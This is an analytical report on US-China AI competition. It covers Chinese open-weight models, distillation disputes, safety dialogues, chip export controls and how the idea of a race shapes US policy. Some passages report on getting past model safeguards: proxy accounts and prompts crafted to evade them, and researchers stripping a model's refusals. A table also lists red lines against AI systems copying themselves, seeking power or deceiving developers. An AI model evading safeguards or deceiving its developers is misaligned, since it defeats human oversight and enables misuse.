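A company short of chips struggles to serve customers around the world from its own data centres. If it publishes its models' weights, customers supply the computing power themselves, and outside developers find faults and make improvements for free. Chinese laboratories also gain from learning from each other how to save computing power. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best of them needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

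In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* concluded that openness lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", as quoted in The News. The commission also thought that Chinese factories and logistics networks produce real-world data as they use AI, and that developers can use this data to improve the next models.

Free models also bring in users, some of whom later pay. According to leaked minutes that circulated online in late July 2026, Liang told investors that most of DeepSeek's revenue came from business customers and might reach hundreds of millions of dollars that year. Companies can run the model on their own servers without paying DeepSeek, so ChinaTalk, which analysed the minutes, infers that these customers pay DeepSeek to run it for them. In February 2025, DeepSeek calculated that R1 could in theory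 bring in $562,027 a day, more than six times its computing costs.

Some Chinese scholars hope that users abroad will bring political influence as well. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng urges China to compete with American companies by using open source and low prices to win over other countries first. His slogan, "encircling the cities from the countryside", comes from Mao Zedong's strategy in the Chinese civil war.

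Openness can also partly make up for a lack of trust in Chinese suppliers. A foreign bank may not want to send customers' records to a server in Hangzhou, where the authorities could demand to see them. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it doesn't have to send the records anywhere. Some risk remains, because nobody can tell from a model's parameters how it will behave in every situation.

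Most of these reasons are stronger for a company that is behind. A developer with plenty of chips, a trusted name and the best model could earn more by charging for access, so Alibaba's decision to close its top model makes commercial sense. But Liang also cares about reputation and recruitment, which would remain reasons for openness even if DeepSeek succeeded.

### What researchers have asked for

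Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has made one of the most detailed Chinese arguments against talk of an AI race. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that race language causes three harms. It hides how much AI development depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders. It rewards speed, so companies and governments share less about risks. It also makes each government suspicious of even the other's precautions.

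Xiao thinks mistrust is especially dangerous because people may mistake an AI failure for an attack. If an AI system caused a power cut during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might have only minutes to decide whether the other side was responsible. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and asks for smaller steps: exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises, shared definitions and a way to communicate about incidents.

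She wants the two governments to manage risks separately from their competition over capabilities. That would be difficult because testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack shows how good it is at cyberattacks, which a rival's intelligence service would want to know.

Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao addresses the hardest military case, AI in nuclear command. Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun asks both countries to bring Britain, France and Russia into that agreement. He concedes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests studying each step of a decision to find where AI would be unacceptable.

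Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped write the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction and asked it to consider a working group on AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wrote a 2024 article in Science with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. In it, they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

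Yao also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Xue and Zeng were among the Chinese signatories in Beijing, and Western signatories over the years have included Hinton and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In the first four statements, the scientists asked for the following.

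| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and spend a third of research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, launch serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its developers |
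| Venice, September 2024 | Governments prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require proof of safety from developers, and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers demonstrate safety before deployment, governments agree on red lines they can verify, and researchers build systems that are safe by design |

Western scientists signed the same texts, so these requests are hard to dismiss as Chinese propaganda. But the signatories spoke for themselves and could not make commitments for either government or any company.

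The requests also show that openness and cooperation on safety can conflict. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and registering every copy would be very difficult. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded CISS, debated the problem with Bengio in Paris in February 2025. She argued that open models are safer because more people can find and fix their faults, and said the secrecy of American companies worried her. Bengio accepted that faults were easier to spot in DeepSeek's models than in ChatGPT, but warned that criminals could also misuse open models. Both arguments have since become stronger because open models are now more useful to both defenders and attackers.

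### The dispute over distillation

American officials say that some of what Chinese companies share was not theirs to share. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

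In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American frontier models. He said they had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to hide their identity, and prompts designed to get round the models' safeguards. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that he promised to share information with companies and coordinate their defences. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to publicly list the groups responsible and allow sanctions against them. In July, Bessent said sanctions and trade blacklisting were "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

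In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among developers, and using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' geographic restrictions.

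It is less clear how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. The agencies called it the core of the six companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". But Kratsios had written, as quoted in Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Congress's advisory commission on China credited openness and industrial data with part of the progress. DeepSeek has also published original engineering that it could not have obtained by questioning a chatbot, including a way to cut the memory its models need. The evidence that distillation saved Chinese companies time and money is stronger than the evidence that it explains their success.

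The Chinese government replied on 9 September. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said she had not read the specific reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation was a common, neutral technique. It said that American companies distilled Chinese models too, so the complaint reflected "anxiety and double standards". It offered talks but threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

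Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly saw the April memo as a sign of American unease about China's open-source models. That unease is real, but it doesn't show whether the accusation is true.

The US agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the two governments mainly disagree about permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows people to distil it, while the American companies block users in China and forbid rivals to distil their models. In Xinhua's account, the Commerce Ministry did not answer the specific charge that Chinese companies used false accounts. The ministry's complaint about monopoly is more persuasive, because if the leading companies can stop others from learning from their models, poorer competitors will find it harder to catch up.

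### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results and claimed that China was trying to get American companies "addicted".

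Their examples suggest that the companies mostly wanted good, cheap software. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and a Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The chairmen found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, and that no American open-weight model ranked higher than tenth in the latest independent comparison they used.

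Garbarino and Moolenaar argued that a cheap Chinese model could become expensive to depend on. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing might restrict access to future models. The House Homeland Security Committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The researchers' description is better evidence of a strategy than the downloads are, though it doesn't show that the strategy works.

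DoorDash's experience suggests that it often doesn't. The delivery company told the committees that it might need up to six months to replace one deeply embedded Chinese model, but could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. According to Bot Mutiny, neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. Beijing also can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's computers, but it can stop newer versions from reaching them.

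The chairmen's security argument is stronger. They reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks by itself. An American developer judged it comparable at this to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the chairmen said had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Researchers spent about $4,400 to weaken the Z.ai model's safeguards, which cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. But an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous, so the argument applies to any developer releasing such a model.

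In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the chairmen's main proposals were to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, require companies to record which models their products contain, and build competitive American open-weight models. The last would most directly address the reason companies chose Chinese models. The Commerce Ministry had already made the obvious Chinese reply in September, when it pointed out that China's open models were available to everyone, including American companies.

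### How freely Chinese companies and researchers can speak

A Chinese executive who disagreed with Beijing's policy on open models would have good reason to keep quiet. In October 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators. Within days they stopped his finance company, Ant Group, from going public in what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history.

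Academics can speak more freely, but many of those foreigners hear from are close to the state. Fu was a senior diplomat, Xue advises the government, and Xi wrote Yao a letter of praise in 2024. These ties make them less independent, but also mean that what they learn from Western scientists may reach decision-makers.

Researchers also tend to criticize Washington rather than Beijing. In her June 2026 essay, Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset and describes Beijing as open to dialogue. She doesn't mention the Chinese plans that call for "first-mover advantage" or victory in technology "battles". In *Divergence without divorce*, written for the state newspaper China Daily, Chen and Chen (2025) similarly blame American decoupling for fragmenting research and contrast it with China's global action plan. These public arguments may be right, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars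 think in private.

Chinese experts depart from the language of cooperation when they want China to compete harder, as Di did in proposing to encircle the cities. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, an AI scientist at Peking University, urged the government to treat AGI like the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. This is close to a Chinese version of the Manhattan Project comparison. Experts also sometimes go further than the government in warning about AI's dangers, as Zeng did when he spoke of extinction at the UN.

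Statements like these, and remarks the speaker never meant to publish, are better evidence of a speaker's own views than repeated official phrases. In the leaked minutes, Liang said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and bought Huawei chips mainly to support China's hardware industry. He also seemed to assume that future AI systems would be open, which matches what he had said in public two years earlier. But in four hours he never brought up the dangers of AGI, the subject on which Chinese researchers have most often asked for cooperation.

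## Are the United States and China in fact racing?

The two countries are racing in some senses of the word. Both governments are trying to win customers and influence for their AI industries, and each has sped up its work on advanced chips because of the other. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to be first to AGI or superintelligence. The public evidence on military AI is too limited to give a firm answer.

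### The race to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, has made the best-known case against this version of the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He accepts that the two countries are rivals in AI, but denies that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to gain permanent power over everyone else.

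He set out much of his evidence with Kristy Loke in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. Beijing was instead helping companies of all sizes get data and compute so that they could use AI. It had also passed a law to strengthen the rights of private businesses, which would make little sense if it planned to bring the industry under central command. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also pointed to safety work, including a new Chinese counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes.

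Some of this evidence is weak. A government can regulate public chatbots while racing in its laboratories, and silence about AGI in public plans proves little, since the Soviet Union hid its Moon programme for 25 years. Money and computing power are harder to hide. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a large state project to build AGI by the American method would need to do.

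But that may reflect China's limited resources rather than its preferences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Liu that betting everything on AGI and ever more compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. The bet might make more sense if the shortage eased.

Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman also think the two countries have different aims. In the June 2026 discussion at Brookings, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman said American laboratories were chasing the prize while the Chinese government and its laboratories were chasing applications. But he thought the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, because it has a political and economic imperative behind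 it there. So China may well be racing, but towards something other than AGI.

A Chinese expert gave a similar account at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. According to *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), the expert said that AGI attracts some interest in China but drives neither Party policy nor most investment, and that hundreds of smaller companies need products that earn money soon. This adds only a little to what Chan and Loke found independently, because it is a second-hand report of one unnamed academic, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which favours cooperation with China.

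The main evidence that China is racing comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they are pursuing AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba and Meta among established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". In 2023, Zhu Songchun asked the government for a national AGI programme.

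These statements show that some Chinese companies and scientists want AGI, but the companies have spent much less on it than their American rivals. Liu reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese speakers also differ on what AGI means. Zhu and Andrew Yao argue that it must be able to act in the physical world, which suggests developing robots as much as larger language models.

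*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Chinese government's 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics as a sign of growing interest from a superpower. This appears to be the $138 billion venture capital fund that Chan described to Congress, with robotics as a key target. If so, it is better evidence for his reading than for a race to superintelligence.

The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing to AGI either. According to Liu, important members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, might arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first, so they restricted chips. Trump's officials talk more about winning, but they disagree about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration has also allowed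 Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that the US isn't consistently racing.

American companies are racing one another to build AGI. The leading ones say openly that they want it and invest huge sums in it, and they would still have rivals if China stopped developing AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify the race.

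### Capability, chips and the economy

In April, Chan (2026) testified to a House committee that China's best models trailed America's by "several months or more" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). In June, Edelman said the American lead could be three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom you ask. The House chairmen's comparison of a Z.ai model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview suggests a gap of about five months in cyberattack skills, but the gap in other skills could be different.

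The gap in computing power is far wider. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in November that it had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't mean that China as a whole has 7 percent of America's compute. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories have probably also used smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

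US companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. When Chan testified, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. By October, their plans added up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

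Despite this, Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier by getting more out of each chip. They rely heavily on a design called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model on a given piece of text. They also store the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and usually reduces performance a little. Distillation helps too, though Chan thinks it doesn't fully explain their progress. None of this shows whether they are trying to overtake the Americans, because a company that only wants customers also has to keep its models close to the best available.

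China's clearest crash programme is in chips. Chan, who rejects the idea of a single AI race, calls this effort "Manhattan Project-like". China is trying to reproduce nearly the whole semiconductor supply chain at home, from chemicals and design software to the machines that print circuits. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of the country's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent in 2025. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Chinese factories remain the bottleneck because they cannot buy the most advanced printing machines, which only the Netherlands can produce. The older machines they use instead spoil more chips and raise the cost of the rest.

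China's semiconductor effort meets the test for an actual race better than anything either government has done about AGI. The United States restricted chips and equipment to preserve its lead, and China responded by speeding up. China had planned since 2014 to lead in all major parts of the industry by 2030, but Chan thinks the controls imposed during Trump's first term and in 2022 and 2023 "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear".

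In the wider economy, the United States and China compete in several areas, and each leads in some. Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in software and China to innovate faster in robots and other machines, because China makes most of the parts and has factories where the machines can be tested. The Chinese company Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, while American developers wait in long queues to connect to the grid.

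AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this economic kind of race to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. The comparison suits chips, which are scarce and which one country can deny to another, better than it suits software, since factories in Ohio and Guangdong can run the same open model at the same time.

### The armed forces

The public record on military AI shows much more about each side's intentions than its capabilities. China's plans call for "intelligentised" warfare, and Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. In 2019, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited Chinese ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's AI budget request then rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.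 So at least one side has been building up with the other in mind, which is part of the definition of an arms race.

Neither government publishes a full account of which AI systems its forces have deployed, how often they fail, or how much commanders would trust them in a crisis. Budgets are a poor substitute for this information, because a navy can spend heavily on software that never works, and a cheap commercial model can be very good at breaking into networks.

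Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. That is reassuring about commercial AI, where Chinese companies still publish leading models, but less so about military units, because outsiders may not notice effective secrecy. The commercial evidence may also be changing, given that Beijing has warned AI experts against travelling to the United States and has discussed limiting foreign access to its best models.

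Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI and national security, worries more about an accident than about either side winning. In June he imagined an anti-aircraft system that used some AI shooting down a plane, and nobody being able to explain what had happened. Each side already suspects the other of fielding AI before it is ready, and they would have less time to talk than in past crises. In a later interview in Geneva, published by Brookings (2026), he said that "mutual anxiety" about AI's effect on national security unites the two countries like no other issue. This shared fear gives both governments a reason to talk, but it also drives a security dilemma.

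### Standards and influence

Both governments openly want their technology to be used around the world. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer, and Beijing tells its officials to build "internationally influential" open-source projects. China hawks and people who think the race is exaggerated agree about Beijing's method. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), which the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies carries on its website, says that China is competing to spread its technology cheaply and efficiently rather than to develop the best. It concludes that America could lose, whereas Chan concludes that "race" is too simple a word.

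By April 2026 Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Developers had also built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. American companies still earned far more from their models, because most of them are closed and customers have to pay to use them.

Some of the competition is not public. Edelman said companies tell him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese open models but do so because it costs about 5 percent as much as using American ones. Chan added that many developers in China love using Anthropic's Claude. Neither group has much reason to publicize this, so published figures probably understate how much each country's programmers depend on the other's AI.

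Formal technical standards are harder to judge. Committee records can show which company proposed a rule for facial recognition, for example, but not whether its government told it to. Edelman blames America's loss of the 5G race on standards, manufacturing and too little investment at the critical time. He remembers that even after the country had built a large 5G network, national security officials despaired that it relied on hardware made elsewhere. Officials can therefore feel that their country lost the race even when it uses the technology widely.

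### Who promoted the race story

Liu's article draws on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how American technology companies and investors used the story of a race with China to seek contracts, looser rules and, in some cases, chip controls. American fears began when China published its national AI plan in 2017. That same year, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

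These are some of the cases Liu describes.

| Who | Message | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Limits on facial recognition would put America behind China | Lighter rules after a privacy scandal |
| Palantir and Scale AI, from about 2019 | The Pentagon must spend more on AI to counter China | Military contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir |
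| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | The free world's survival depends on reaching AGI first | Investors for his fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | America must prevail over "autocratic" Chinese AI | Faster data-centre building, access to copyrighted training data |
| Nvidia, 2025 | America wins by selling its technology to the world | Chip sales in China |

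The most damaging case is from 2017, when Altman told US intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese project while asking for money to keep pace with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". By 2025 the pitch had become routine, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on what became the AI Action Plan.

Some of the people who promoted the story had worked on catastrophic risks from AI and weren't selling anything. Liu reports that the think tanks RAND and CSET helped shape the Biden administration's thinking, and that both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Liu discloses that the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Hashim, one of the study's four authors, edits Transformer.

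### Whether the speakers' interests matter

A claim that serves its speaker's interest may still be true. Liu accepts that some advocates of the race story are sincere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. They could believe this and also profit from it. Aschenbrenner's fund could count as evidence that he is sincere, since it invests in the energy and chip companies that would do well if he were right.

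When people benefit from a claim being believed, their word is weaker evidence for it, so the claim needs other support. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. The companies do know more than the public about their own models, but it is much less clear that they know more about Beijing's intentions, so there is little reason to defer to them on that subject.

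Some of the companies' claims fit badly with other evidence. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Chan's figures for the largest companies show the American ones spending far more than the Chinese ones, although these figures are more recent and leave out military budgets. Other claims have support from outside the companies. For example, China's State Council wrote that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030.

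The companies also disagree about how to win the race. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which also hinder Chinese competitors, while Nvidia calls such controls "misguided". Each says its own policy would help America win. Commercial interest therefore better explains why so many companies describe AI development as a race than what any of them believe about China.

People who deny that there is a race also have interests. Chinese officials would like the chip controls to end, and a Chinese academic speaking to foreigners may be careful not to alarm them. Researchers who want an AI treaty have reason to hope that China isn't racing. The case against a Chinese race to AGI is still better than the case for one, because the case against is based partly on how Beijing has used its money and compute. The same kind of evidence supports the claim that the two countries are racing in chips and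 competing for users abroad.

### Why the answer could change

Most of the evidence about China's aims comes from a period when being first to a new model brought a temporary advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. This could happen if AI took over most AI research. Rendall and colleagues think we are arguably already seeing the early stages of this, because AI agents now do so much of the programming at AI companies.

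If Chinese developers stay five months behind and AI doubles the speed of research in both countries, those five months will contain what used to be ten months of progress, leaving China further behind in ability. If only the leader speeds up, the delay itself will grow. Compute would also matter more, because a company could use spare chips to run AI systems that do research, and China has few spare chips according to Epoch AI's figures.

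Against this, Chinese companies could still distil American models, and some analysts think spying would make any lead short-lived.

Chinese leaders who came to believe in such a lead could pool the country's chips in one project, step up espionage, threaten American data centres, or press for an agreement while they still had something to offer. Only pooling chips would be a race in the usual sense. It would probably leave traces, such as scarce chips going to a few laboratories, an AGI target in a national plan, or leading Chinese companies no longer publishing their models. The Commerce Ministry's talks about restricting foreign access may be an early sign that companies will stop publishing, though officials could also want restrictions for commercial reasons.

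Belief in a race could also start one before the technology itself gives either country a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American claim that a race is underway becomes widely accepted. Rhodium Group, a research firm, already sees a "snowball effect" in technology controls, in which stronger American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

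Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that people in the same government may disagree completely about the stakes and still support the same policies. One official might want more data centres because he expects superintelligence, and another because she sees AI as an important but ordinary industry. Observers in Beijing would see the same data centres either way and would have to guess which official was in charge.

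## What policies has the race framing been used to justify?

Since 2025, US officials have cited the race with China to justify freeing AI companies from state laws and restricting where American companies may sell their chips. They have also used it to defend both stopping and resuming chip sales to China. The justification for each policy depends on whether it would help the United States take or keep the lead.

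### Overriding state AI laws

In March 2025, according to Abiri, OpenAI told the White House that a "patchwork" of state rules risked "undermining America's leadership position", and Google asked for federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on frontier models. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the race to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November Republicans were circulating similar language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That attempt also failed, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

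Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which said that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president can't cancel a state law, so he used lawsuits and funding conditions. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband funds. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

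The race argument is strongest on the cost of complying with different state laws. A company that has to satisfy 50 sets of rules spends money on lawyers that it could have spent on engineers. A single set of rules would solve that problem whether it was strict or lenient, but Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" one. He also said that the patchwork hurts start-ups most, yet the American models that lead China's come largely from a few companies that can afford plenty of lawyers. His other two complaints, that state laws force ideological bias into models and that they regulate business beyond state borders, don't depend on competition with China. He also told his advisers to leave alone state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI, so he evidently thought the country could win with some of the patchwork in place.

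In 2026, proposals to preempt state laws began to include federal AI rules. A June draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power for the federal government to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

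That bargain is hard to justify with the argument in Trump's December order. If regulation makes a country lose the AI race, the administration should worry far more about a federal power to block a model than about Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump singled out. The bargain looks more like an ordinary deal in Congress, where each side gets something it already wanted. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterms, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought that the results could help bring about a federal standard.

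### The order on sharing advanced models

By spring 2026 some officials wanted the government to see the most powerful models before the public did. In April, Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May but called it off a few hours before the ceremony, saying it might get in the way of the American lead. Two days earlier, Vance had said the president wanted to "win the AI race against all other countries" while trying to "balance that safety against innovation".

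Reporters heard other explanations for the postponement. Some of Nextgov's sources in *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several technology executives couldn't make the ceremony. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) mentions reported phone calls to Trump from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other industry figures. Trump may still have meant what he said about China, but China was probably not his only reason for the delay.

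Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. A commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the shorter period as the only major difference from the leaked draft and calls the result a win for the administration's safety camp.

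So the lead that Trump was protecting in May came to about 60 days per model, under a scheme that companies could decline. Even that probably overstates the lead at stake, because developers can train their next model while officials test the current one, and Chinese developers can't distil a model until they can query it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks testing is reasonable but told Binkley and O'Brien that slow government reviews could have a "very large cost" in speed. That is a reason for the government to hire enough testers rather than forgo reviews.

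### Chip exports, tightened and loosened

Chip policy has moved in both directions since Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing in tiers, plus controls on some model weights | Tighter, on paper |
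| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the government | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much faster H200, for a 25 percent share | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences needed for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

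Officials also cited the race to defend loosening export controls on chips. Trump said that the H200 sales would "keep America's lead in AI". In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. House Republicans later used the same word about Chinese models in American companies.

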